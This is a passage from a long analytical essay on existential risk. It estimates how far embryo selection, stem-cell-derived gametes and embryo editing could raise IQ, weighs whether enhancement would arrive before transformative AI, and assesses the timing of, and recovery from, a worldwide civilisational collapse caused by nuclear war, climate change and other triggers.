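| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 19.7 |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises the gain by only 63%, because embryos with exceptional scores are rare. More accurate scores help more, but R² has to quadruple to double the gain. The gains in the last column are close to the upper limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by Gwern, estimated from data available in 2016 and 2017 that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variation in measured IQ, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points.

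Companies' figures can make the gain from embryo selection sound larger than it is. In November, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reported that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average, which is what parents can expect without selection. Even a 7-point gain would require a predictor with an R² of about 0.19. Geneticists have criticised Nucleus's trait predictions, including those for IQ, as inaccurate.

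### Why real gains are smaller

The formula assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, which is usually false. Parents who pass on genes associated with success at school also tend to give their children a home that helps them learn. A score built by comparing strangers reflects some of that help, but siblings share the same home, so this part of the score's accuracy is lost when choosing between embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates 100 families choosing from ten embryos each, and sets heritability within families at only 0.14. With that figure, the formula for IQ gives a gain of about 6 points, even for a score that captured every relevant gene. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European volunteers in the large genetic databases.

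Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. With five embryos and an R² of 0.05, the gain falls below 3 IQ points. The embryo with the best score may also fail to implant, or the parents may prefer another because the top scorer has a higher risk of some disease. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

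Even the full 5 points would be hard to notice in any one family. Siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, so a child with that advantage would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 64% of the time. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

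### Eggs and sperm from other cells

The same paper describes much greater potential in turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, which would complement embryo selection. A couple could have hundreds of embryos without surgery to collect eggs, though the table shows that this alone adds only a few points. Laboratories could also run several generations of selection before anyone was born.

EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea of iterated embryo selection to a 2009 description by Carl Shulman. Scientists would read the DNA of a group of embryos, choose the best, turn stem cells from those into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. They would repeat the cycle as often as they liked and implant only an embryo from the last round. Several generations of selection could then take a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up, and might raise a trait by several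 standard deviations.

Shulman and Bostrom calculated the possible gains by assuming that IQ has a genetic standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. This corresponds to an R² of 0.5, which would require far better knowledge of the relevant genes than anyone has now. Under that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points, the best of 100 gains 18.8 and the best of 1,000 gains 24.3. Choosing one embryo in ten for five rounds gains up to 65 points, and doing so for ten rounds gains up to 130. Nobody knows what an IQ of 230 would mean, because tests can't measure it. With a present-day R² of 0.10, five rounds would add at most about 26 points, and probably fewer, because each round reduces the genetic variation and makes the embryos less genetically similar to the people on whom researchers tested the score.

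Repeated selection could also leave parents only distantly related to their child. Embryos from one couple are siblings, and breeding siblings together for several rounds would bring out harmful recessive genes, so laboratories would have to use other donors. If they crossed unrelated lines at every round, a child born after three rounds would have eight genetic contributors, each as distantly related as a great-grandparent. Many parents would refuse that. Other proposals, such as assembling a cell from the best of each parent's chromosomes, would keep the child fully related to the couple, but they are also untested in people.

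The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by this route. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University placed the nuclei of skin cells in donor eggs and induced them to shed half their chromosomes, as an egg must, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Start-ups such as Conception in California have been trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, mainly for people who can't have children otherwise. British law bars clinics from using laboratory-made eggs or sperm in treatment. The United States has no specific ban, but a company would probably need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and the federal government does not fund research on human embryos.

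### Editing embryos

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it could introduce variants that neither parent has. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos in 2018 to try to make children resistant to HIV, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. He says the three resulting children are healthy, but nobody has independently examined them.

He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, something early embryos do badly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried to correct a gene for blindness in 2020, the repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost the whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, nicks only one strand and changes a single genetic letter. In June, Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Egli's team had used it to alter two genes, one that affects cholesterol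 and one that affects blood, without the extensive damage seen before. *Nature* published the study in September. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* describes separate experiments in which the method was also precise.

The edits still missed some cells, leaving embryos with a mosaic of altered and unaltered cells. Nobody can reliably detect this before a pregnancy, because embryologists can safely remove only a few cells for testing and the rest may differ. Štěpán Jeřábek, the study's first author, says in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many safety questions need answers before anyone considers clinical use.

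For enhancement, the number of edits matters even more than their accuracy. Egli guesses that scientists could combine three or four edits in one embryo, "maybe even five". Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all very slightly. Gwern, in *Embryo editing*, cites a 2015 study in which the strongest variant had an effect of about half an IQ point. Five edits of that size would add about 2.5 points, less than choosing the best of ten embryos does. A gain of 30 points would take at least sixty edits. Editing some of the variants may also do nothing, because they only tend to sit near the ones that affect intelligence.

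Editing is not very useful against inherited disease either, because IVF clinics can usually find an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that couples who would pass one of them to every embryo account for fewer than a dozen US births a year. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, concluded from the small numbers that the technology's real use is enhancement.

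Every year for about a decade, the US Congress has attached a clause to spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Many other countries also forbid such trials. But the US ban could lapse in any year, and NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules. Cathy Tie, whose start-up Origin Genomics is testing the editing of disease genes, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal limits. Preventive, another start-up, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio, which makes intelligence a key part of its pitch, has considered trials in adults in a lightly regulated zone of Honduras.

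Estimates of when embryo editing will be ready range from one year to more than a decade. Berry said a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. In June 2025 Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought clinical use was three to five years away. Three scientific and industry bodies wrote in May 2025 that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". These estimates are partly compatible, since a company could start a pregnancy long before anyone understood the risks.

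### From the laboratory to the workplace

A child takes about 20 to 25 years to reach working age, and a researcher often needs several more years to do important work. The table adds only the 20 to 25 years to a rough date for each method. The dates for editing are based on Amato and the three bodies, but the dates for laboratory-made eggs and repeated selection are guesses.

| Method | Ready for use | First births | First adults at work |
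|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | Already | About 2020 | 2040 to 2045 |
| Editing a few genes | 2028 to 2039 | 2029 to 2040 | 2049 to 2065 |
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos from laboratory-made eggs | 2032 to 2045 | 2034 to 2047 | 2054 to 2072 |
| Repeated selection | 2036 to 2055 | 2038 to 2057 | 2058 to 2082 |

Only repeated selection, or editing at far more sites than Egli thinks possible, would produce strongly enhanced people. The marker event is therefore unlikely before about 2060 and could easily come after 2080. It may never come if human eggs prove too hard to make or governments keep the technology illegal.

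Few enhanced children would probably be born at first. IVF accounted for 2.6% of US births in 2023, or about 96,000 children. If one in ten of those families used a strong new method, about 10,000 enhanced children would be born each year, but reaching that level would probably take a decade or more after the first birth. Cautious regulators might also want to watch the first children grow up before allowing more, which would delay the marker until the next century.

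### What the impact might be

Supporters mainly hope that enhancement will increase scientific ability. A small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high ability. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145, or about 5,000 of the children born in the United States each year. If every American IVF child gained 5 points, that number would rise by about 240, or 5%. If 10,000 children a year gained 30 points, it would rise by nearly 1,600, or about a third. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes an extreme case in which the average member of a population is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

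These sums assume that the effects of many genes add up. A commenter on an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that the evidence covers only small differences among ordinary people, and that the side effects of combining hundreds of rare choices would take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that promotes reprogenetics, partly agrees. He expects parents to stop at a few standard deviations because extreme values of almost any trait, such as brain size or metabolic rate, would eventually harm health. High intelligence also doesn't guarantee good science, which depends on curiosity, persistence and judgement as well.

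Health gains could begin sooner and reach more people. The same technology can select against heart disease or diabetes, and far more parents want a healthy child than a brilliant one. But many of these diseases appear in middle age, so the largest health benefits would come decades after any benefit to science.

The social harms would begin much earlier, when parents start to buy the technology. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. If enhanced families married one another, the advantage could build up over generations. The three scientific and industry bodies warned that enhancement for a privileged few might create a new branch of human evolution. This would take many generations of strong enhancement and little intermarriage between enhanced and unenhanced people, so it is a much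 more distant danger than ordinary inequality.

Parents might also feel they had no choice. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks reluctant users are more likely than eager ones. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and comes to see changing a child's skin colour as both abhorrent and responsible. Governments could apply more direct pressure, as many did in the twentieth century when they sterilised people they considered unfit. Benson-Tilsen says his aim is the opposite of this eugenics, because parents would decide and nobody would impose a single idea of good traits. A critic in the discussion of his *New cause area* answers that he won't control how societies use the technology, and that people who regard others as genetically inferior have usually mistreated them. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would vary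 too much to form a distinct group, and that the technology should be cheap and widely available. His reply is more convincing for modest enhancement than for gains of several standard deviations.

If most parents chose the same variants, humanity would also lose some genetic diversity and some protection against new diseases. That is a minor concern while only a few per cent of children are born through IVF. Rivalry between states could matter sooner. A government that believed a rival was raising a generation of exceptional scientists might subsidise enhancement and relax its safety rules. But leaders rarely make costly investments that take twenty-five years to pay off, so more governments may fear a rival's programme than start their own.

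### Does enhancement come too late?

The most common objection to working on enhancement is that AI will transform the world before any enhanced child grows up. Even 2060 would be early for the first strongly enhanced adults, and interpolating Ord's forecast as before gives about a 70% chance of transformative AI by then. Many forecasters would put that chance higher.

Benson-Tilsen answers the objection in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026). He uses "AGI" to mean AI that would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He thinks it will probably destroy humanity, and that aligning it may be too hard for people as they are. More intelligent people might solve alignment, keep a ban on AGI in force, or avoid the danger in a way nobody has thought of yet. He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within fifteen years,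 so his argument depends on the chance that it arrives later.

Suppose that each year AGI has a 5% chance of arriving if it hasn't already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 0.95^40, or 12.9%, after 40 years and 0.95^50, or 7.7%, after 50. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and faster research brought that forward to year 40, humanity's chance of survival would rise by about 5 percentage points. At a 10% yearly chance, AGI would more likely than not arrive within seven years, but the same ten-year speedup would still add 0.9^40 − 0.9^50, or about 1 point. Under Ord's forecast, it would add about 4 points.

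The arithmetic is right, and a single percentage point of existential risk is a lot. But each figure is only the chance that AGI arrives between year 40 and year 50. Treating it as the reduction in risk assumes that AGI would always be fatal without enhancement, and that enhancement would always prevent this. If AGI had a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and enhanced people had a one in three chance of preventing it, the 5 points would shrink to about half a point.

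Ten years is also a large acceleration. Bringing safety forward by one year, from year 50 to year 49, gains 0.4 points at a 5% yearly chance and 0.06 points at 10%, before allowing for those assumptions. Year 40 is 2066, so enhanced people would have to be born by about 2040 to grow up and spend even five years on the problem by then. That is near the early end of the range for repeated selection.

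Benson-Tilsen also doubts that AGI is close because he thinks present models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, and that AI speeds up coding more than the research that matters most. The hundreds of mathematical problems that an OpenAI model solved or advanced this autumn are hard to explain as imitation. Epoch's test, in which models failed to match a recent human invention, fits his view better. But his case for genetic enhancement requires only a modest chance that AGI arrives late, and Ord's forecast includes such a chance.

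Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would work on it if he thought it would be faster. But he doubts it would be without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Billions of living people provide natural evidence about which genes affect intelligence, while brain implants and drugs require experiments that may each take months or years to show a result. Adult brains are also less flexible and harder to reach than a single cell. These reasons suggest adult enhancement would be difficult, but they don't show that it would take longer than a method that requires a twenty-year wait.

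His essay deliberately leaves out the ways in which enhancement could increase the danger from AI. The most obvious is that enhanced people might build AGI sooner. AI companies pay very well for mathematical talent, and nothing ensures that this talent would go to alignment instead. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 5% and safety would come in year 50 without enhancement. If enhanced people brought safety forward to year 40 but roughly doubled the yearly chance of AGI over the preceding ten years, the whole gain would disappear. Benson-Tilsen believes that alignment depends more on deep insight than on money or equipment, so great ability should help alignment more than AI development. That may be true of alignment, but new insights have also driven much of the progress in AI.

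Another commenter on *New cause area* fears "unaligned" people, who would combine exceptional ability with ordinary tribalism or cruelty, and wants any enhancement programme to improve character too. They also think that direct work on alignment is more tractable, and that a safe AI could later help develop enhancement. Someone else points out that removing lead from children's surroundings may raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomes this but replies that it can't produce the very exceptional people he thinks humanity needs.

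His case is strongest if governments slow AI down. He regards a pause as the top priority, but thinks it will eventually fail unless people use the time to find a lasting solution. If a pause cut the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 2%, bringing safety forward from year 50 to year 40 would be worth about 8 points on his assumptions, because humanity would be much more likely to reach those years without AGI.

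## When might civilisation collapse, and could it recover?

Genetic enhancement would need working clinics, laboratories and governments for at least another thirty or forty years. A worldwide collapse would remove them, and would probably also delay advanced AI. The timing of a collapse is harder to estimate than that of an epidemic or a new technology, partly because people use the word "collapse" for very different events.

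### What counts as a collapse

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defines societal collapse as state, economic and population collapse happening together, fairly quickly and for a long time. A state collapses when its government falls apart, an economic collapse is the breakdown of an economy, and a population collapses when a large number of people die.

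The fall of one state can even help the people who lived under it. Somalia's government fell in 1991, after more than two decades of dictatorship. Ten years later, by Kemp's figures, deaths in childbirth were down 30%, infant mortality was down 24%, and most measures of welfare had improved more than in neighbouring countries. When the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but skeletons from the following period are taller and have healthier teeth. Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that this was partly because many people had died and the remaining workers could demand higher wages.

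A worldwide collapse has never happened. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020) defines it as the failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government. Her definition requires more to fail than Kemp's does, but for less time. The marker event for collapse, a worldwide loss of population and state capacity, is close to both definitions.

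A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. When a collapse might happen and how likely humanity would be to recover are therefore separate questions, with largely different evidence on each.

### How long past states lasted

One way to estimate the risk is to look at how long states have lasted. Kemp's Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), described in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), gives start and end dates for over 440 states across 5,000 years. The average state lasted 326 years, but the average empire of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155.

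An earlier study of 42 empires found that their risk of ending was constant, so an empire was as likely to fall at age 20 as at age 200. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to a larger dataset. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the same pattern appeared in both 324 states from MOROS and 291 from Seshat, a separate historical database.

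States therefore age differently from people. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so almost nobody lives far past 100. The risk for states stops rising, so a few survive for a very long time, such as the Byzantine Empire, which lasted more than a thousand years.

The biggest problem with using these figures is that most of the endings were not collapses. MOROS counts changes of dynasty in China as endings, along with Rome's change from republic to empire. CSER, Kemp's research centre, has also recorded the data under a stricter definition, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That definition would still count a state that became a peaceful and prosperous province of another empire.

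If each of today's roughly 205 states had a constant 1 in 326 (0.31%) risk of ending each year, about two would end every three years. If their fates were independent, the chance of all of them ending in the same decade would be practically zero. A worldwide collapse needs a common cause or failures that spread from one state to the next, and we can't infer how often either occurs from the average lifespan of a state.

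Groups of connected states are a better comparison, but there are few examples. Around 1200 BCE, a network of trading states that included Egypt, Mycenaean Greece and Babylonia began to break down, and most of it collapsed in under a century. Modern states depend on one another far more. Their connections can spread large failures, but they can also stop small ones from growing, because states can send each other food, loans and engineers.

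The modern world also has no neighbour to conquer it. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the states of the Old World, and in the model's standard runs 70% of them are annexed by other states. The other 30%, including all the largest empires, fall to internal crises. If history is similar, most of the states in the data ended by conquest, which could not end civilisation as a whole.

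Even the ageing pattern may not apply to modern governments. *Cliophysics*, which studies them, finds that in some countries the risk of regime change is high at first, then low, then high again. Scheffer reasonably told the University of Exeter that people can't expect modern societies to be immune to the forces that brought down older ones, but this doesn't tell us when a collapse might happen.

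A more promising use of the past is to look for warning signs. Systems close to a breakdown often recover more slowly from each shock. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Researchers could in principle look for the same slowing in modern economies, though the global economy has had few shocks large enough to compare.

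### How likely is nuclear war?

A second approach is to estimate how often each event that could cause a collapse will happen. Kemp's own forecast takes this approach, though he gives no numbers. "We can't put a date on Doomsday," he told Carrington (2025) in *'Self-termination is most likely'*. He expects competing states and companies to keep building more dangerous weapons, and he thinks an arms race that goes on for centuries will end in nuclear war or something worse. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of his book, nevertheless finds it less relevant to readers who fear nuclear war than to those who fear ecological breakdown.

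The simplest estimate of the risk of nuclear attack uses the 81 years since the last one. A standard rule of thumb for an event that has not happened in *n* years is that its yearly chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1.2%. But the record is consistent with a wide range of rates, and only those above about 3% a year look unlikely. The chance of getting through those 81 years without an attack would have been 44% at a rate of 1% a year, and 92% at 0.1%.

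Close calls provide more data. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses eight of them in the formula

λ = (*N*α/*T*) × *p*,

where λ is the yearly hazard, *N* is the number of close calls, *T* is the number of years, *p* is the chance that a close call escalates into war, and α is an uncertain factor that scales the count. If α is 1 and *T* is 81 years, there is a close call about every ten years. The hazard is then 0.1% a year if one close call in a hundred leads to war, and 1% if one in ten does.

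Nobody can measure *p*, because no close call has ever led to war. The paper draws α and *p* from ranges chosen in advance, so its results depend on those choices, and it presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts. The number of close calls is also debatable. Kemp counts a dozen or more, which would raise the hazard by at least half.

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters for the probability of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. In an earlier survey, conducted by the American senator Richard Lugar in 2005, security specialists on average gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened, which is consistent with a 29% chance.

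| Method | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Years without an attack | Any nuclear attack | About 1.2%, though anything up to 3% fits |
| Eight close calls, of which 1% to 10% escalate | Nuclear war | 0.1% to 1% |
| Specialists, 2024 | War killing over 10 million | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | War killing over 10 million | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single bomb used on a battlefield, for example, would count only in the first row. For a war large enough to threaten civilisation, a probability of roughly 0.05% to 0.5% a year seems reasonable, or 2% to 22% over fifty years.

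Most of the deaths in such a war might come from hunger. Burning cities could put soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people in this way, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. The main dispute is about how much soot would rise high enough to last. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that far less would. Many countries would also still have working governments, which could ration food and change what farmers grow.

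### Climate, food and power

Climate change has no comparable yearly chance, because it builds up over time. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That much warming would cause great harm, but the harm most likely to bring down governments is indirect. Richards, Lupton and Allwood, in a chapter of the anthology edited by Beard and Hobson, review the literature and map how warming could lead to food shortages and then to the collapse of societies. The map helps identify what to strengthen, but a chain of events can be very unlikely as a whole even if each link is plausible.

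Most of these triggers threaten the food supply. According to Kemp, wheat, rice and maize provide about two-thirds of the world's food energy, so a bad year in a few growing regions affects everyone. A British and American taskforce concluded in 2015 that crop failures of a size once expected every hundred years could come every thirty years by 2040. But such a failure would cut world production by less than a tenth. The world holds more than three months' supply of cereals and feeds a large part of each harvest to animals. Prices would rise sharply and poor people would go hungry, but most states would survive.

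A volcano could do more damage. Cassidy and Mani estimated in *Nature* in 2022 that an eruption as large as Tambora's in 1815 has about a one in six chance of happening per century. The 1815 eruption ruined harvests in Europe and North America the next summer and caused famine, but no general collapse followed. Mani, Tzachor and Cole add in the same anthology that a smaller eruption could do worldwide harm if it happened near a busy shipping route or a cluster of important factories.

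Solar storms pose a similar danger to power systems. Estimates of the chance of a storm as strong as the one in 1859 run from under 2% to about 12% per decade. Such a storm could destroy large transformers, which take many months to replace. But damage would vary by region, and a collapse by Rodriguez's definition requires almost every region to fail for six months.

An estimate that adds up triggers in this way should multiply the probability of each by the chance that it leads to worldwide collapse. That chance appears small for everything except a large nuclear war, because there have been many famines, eruptions and depressions and never a worldwide collapse. But two or three triggers could happen together, and there is much less historical evidence about that.

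### Slow decline

Some writers expect collapse without a sudden trigger. The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their computer model, World3, links population, food, industrial output, pollution and natural resources. In the standard run, resources become harder to extract, so mining and drilling take a growing share of investment. Eventually too little is left to replace worn-out factories, and industry shrinks. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, food production falls, and so does the population. The turning point comes in the first half of this century.

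In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared several World3 scenarios with real data and found that two fitted best. In one, the world has twice as many resources as in the standard run, and pollution causes a collapse from about 2040. In the other, technology improves quickly, and growth slows without a collapse. In 2023, Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's inputs to match the data more closely. Their version still shows a collapse, but most of its peaks are higher and come a few years later than before.

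Herrington's result also illustrates the best objection to the model. The scenarios follow almost the same path until growth stops, so fifty years of good fit can't show which ending to expect. Economists such as William Nordhaus objected from the start that early models of this kind left out prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people find more, use less or switch to aluminium. World3 also treats all non-renewable resources as one stock, although the world could run short of one and have plenty of another. Nebel and colleagues expect the downturn to begin within about a decade, so there will soon be a clear test of their version.

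In structural-demographic theory, the causes of collapse are political. Jack Goldstone developed the theory, and Peter Turchin has done the most to extend it. As a population grows, wages fall and wealth moves to the top. The number of rich people grows while the number of powerful positions stays about the same, so ambitious people who have missed out compete for power and recruit supporters among the poor. The state weakens, and a rebellion or civil war follows. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, the first states take about 500 years to reach this point, and their successors take only about 200 because they start with larger populations.

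Kemp agrees that inequality makes states fragile, but he thinks the rich cooperate more than Turchin allows. He adds that when a few people hold most of the power, they are often the last to suffer from a growing danger and so have little reason to act on it.

In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that political instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the following decade, and the years around 2020 were turbulent. But one successful broad prediction is weak support for the theory, and he predicted unrest rather than collapse. The theory is based on farming societies in which population growth pushed wages down, whereas populations in most rich countries have almost stopped growing. It also describes single states, so it would predict a worldwide collapse only if many large states reached a crisis at the same time.

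Falling birth rates work much more slowly. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If the world average settled at 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. A population of 10 billion would then take nearly seven generations, or about 200 years, to fall below 1 billion.

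Nobody can predict birth rates that far ahead, and groups that have many children would make up a growing share of the population. Decline at this speed also leaves time to adapt. Japan's population has fallen for more than fifteen years, yet its government and infrastructure still work well. An ageing world might produce fewer new ideas and have fewer people to deal with an emergency, but depopulation is very unlikely to cause the marker event this century.

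### Would enough people survive?

A catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the world at 100 to 1,000 people, provided it has a reasonable balance of men and women.

| Deaths | Other damage | Survivors at first | Rodriguez's view of extinction within about a generation |
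|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure and a worse winter | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse at all, because four billion people could probably keep essential systems running in at least some places. If those systems did fail everywhere, survivors could live on stored food and supplies for one to ten years while they learned to farm, hunt and fish. She expects tens of millions to manage it. In the last case, she thinks later shocks might reduce the survivors to tens of thousands. She expects extinction to become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

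Much of her confidence comes from the number of separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, that chance would be 45%, but it's hard to see why almost all groups that large would die out.

As she points out, this calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a disaster that killed everyone in every group, such as ten years of severe cold worldwide, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez replies that disasters rarely affect all regions equally. A nuclear winter might end farming in the northern hemisphere but spare parts of the southern. In 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely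 to kill us all*, she also argues that some people would find a way to eat during the cold years.

A lack of survival skills is a better reason for doubt. In the nineteenth century, more than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Most city dwellers would be no better prepared. But one or two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million people would already know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she spent only five to ten hours on this part, but her conclusion would hold even if the numbers were fairly far off.

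### Could the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez leaves out the possibility that people survive a collapse but remain poor for centuries until something else kills them. Ord in *The Precipice* and the philosopher William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) both consider this possibility and think civilisation would probably recover. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that they don't depend on rare luck. Survivors would also have advantages the first farmers lacked, including better crops, domestic animals, tools and books.

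Kemp's account of how states began supports this point. He said on The Great Simplification that states arose independently in five regions. In his theory, states need a food that rulers can see, store and take, weapons that a few people can control, and land that is hard to leave. People in Papua New Guinea took up farming early, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which soon spoil, and they never formed a state. Survivors of a modern collapse would have wheat, rice, maize and many guns, so hierarchical states would probably return, though they might be brutal.

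Industry is less certain to return because it began only once. Metal would be easy to find, since ruined cities contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Bostrom's worry that coal and oil will have been used up is more serious, and MacAskill gives it as a reason to leave the remaining coal in the ground.

The world still has about a trillion tonnes of proven coal reserves, more than 3,000 times what Britain mined in 1913, its record year. Much of this coal lies too deep to mine without modern machines, but some is in open pits that miners have already dug. At today's rate of use the reserves would last little more than a century, so a collapse in 2150 could leave survivors much worse off than one in 2040.

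Coal may not be essential either. Britain's first large cotton mills ran on water power, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. Survivors who knew about electricity could build small hydroelectric dams long before they could build a deep mine. Charcoal needs a great deal of forest, and rivers are not always where people want factories, so industry without coal would probably grow more slowly and in fewer places, but nothing suggests it would be impossible.

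Recovery time would depend on how many people survived. After a 90% loss, the world would have as many people as it had shortly before the Industrial Revolution, so recovery might take a century or two if knowledge survived. After a 99.99% loss, the population would have to grow 1,250-fold to reach a billion, about the population in 1800. That would take about 700 years at 1% annual growth and 7,000 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the rate before modern medicine. Industry could return with far fewer than a billion people, but specialised trades need large markets. Most books would also rot within 700 years, so people would have to keep copying them to preserve what they contain.

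By contrast, according to Penguin's summary of *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp thinks a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". He has good reasons to expect it to be worse than past ones. When Rome fell, about 90% of its people were farmers, and many could carry on much as before. More than half of humanity now lives in cities, and the share should reach about two-thirds by 2050. An average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including fuel and electricity, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter. After a collapse, some 10,000 nuclear warheads would still exist, and the climate would keep changing whether or not anyone could respond.

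These are strong reasons to think that a collapse would be worldwide and very deadly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent. Greater dependence on cities means more deaths at the start, but the survivors would be the people who depended on cities least. Kemp's own history includes collapses with and without recovery. Nobody rebuilt Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi that its inhabitants abandoned in the Middle Ages, but dozens of later kingdoms imitated Rome. Humanity as a whole would need only one successful recovery somewhere, so the failures matter less than the successes.

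Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If the yearly chance of a large nuclear war is 0.3%, the chance of at least one in a century is 26%. If one in five such wars caused a worldwide collapse, Ord's figure would mean that about one in fifty of those collapses was permanent. Kemp, who with Carla Zoe Cremer has criticised the methods behind such estimates, would presumably put that share much higher. Their disagreement greatly affects estimates of how bad a collapse would be, but not estimates of when it would happen.

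### Counting each catastrophe once

Collapse often results from something else in this ranking. If an engineered epidemic kills a fifth of humanity and governments then fall apart, both marker events have occurred in a single catastrophe. Adding the risk of collapse to the risks from AI and disease counts that case twice.

The remedy is to divide the total risk of collapse by first cause, then remove the causes that are already ranked separately. The chance of collapse from each cause is the chance that the cause occurs multiplied by the chance that it then leads to collapse. The table does this for the next fifty years. The 14% for nuclear war corresponds to 0.3% a year, and the 6% for epidemics is within the range that the historical and survey evidence supports, but the other figures are invented.

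| First cause | Chance of the cause | Chance that it leads to collapse | Chance of collapse from this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
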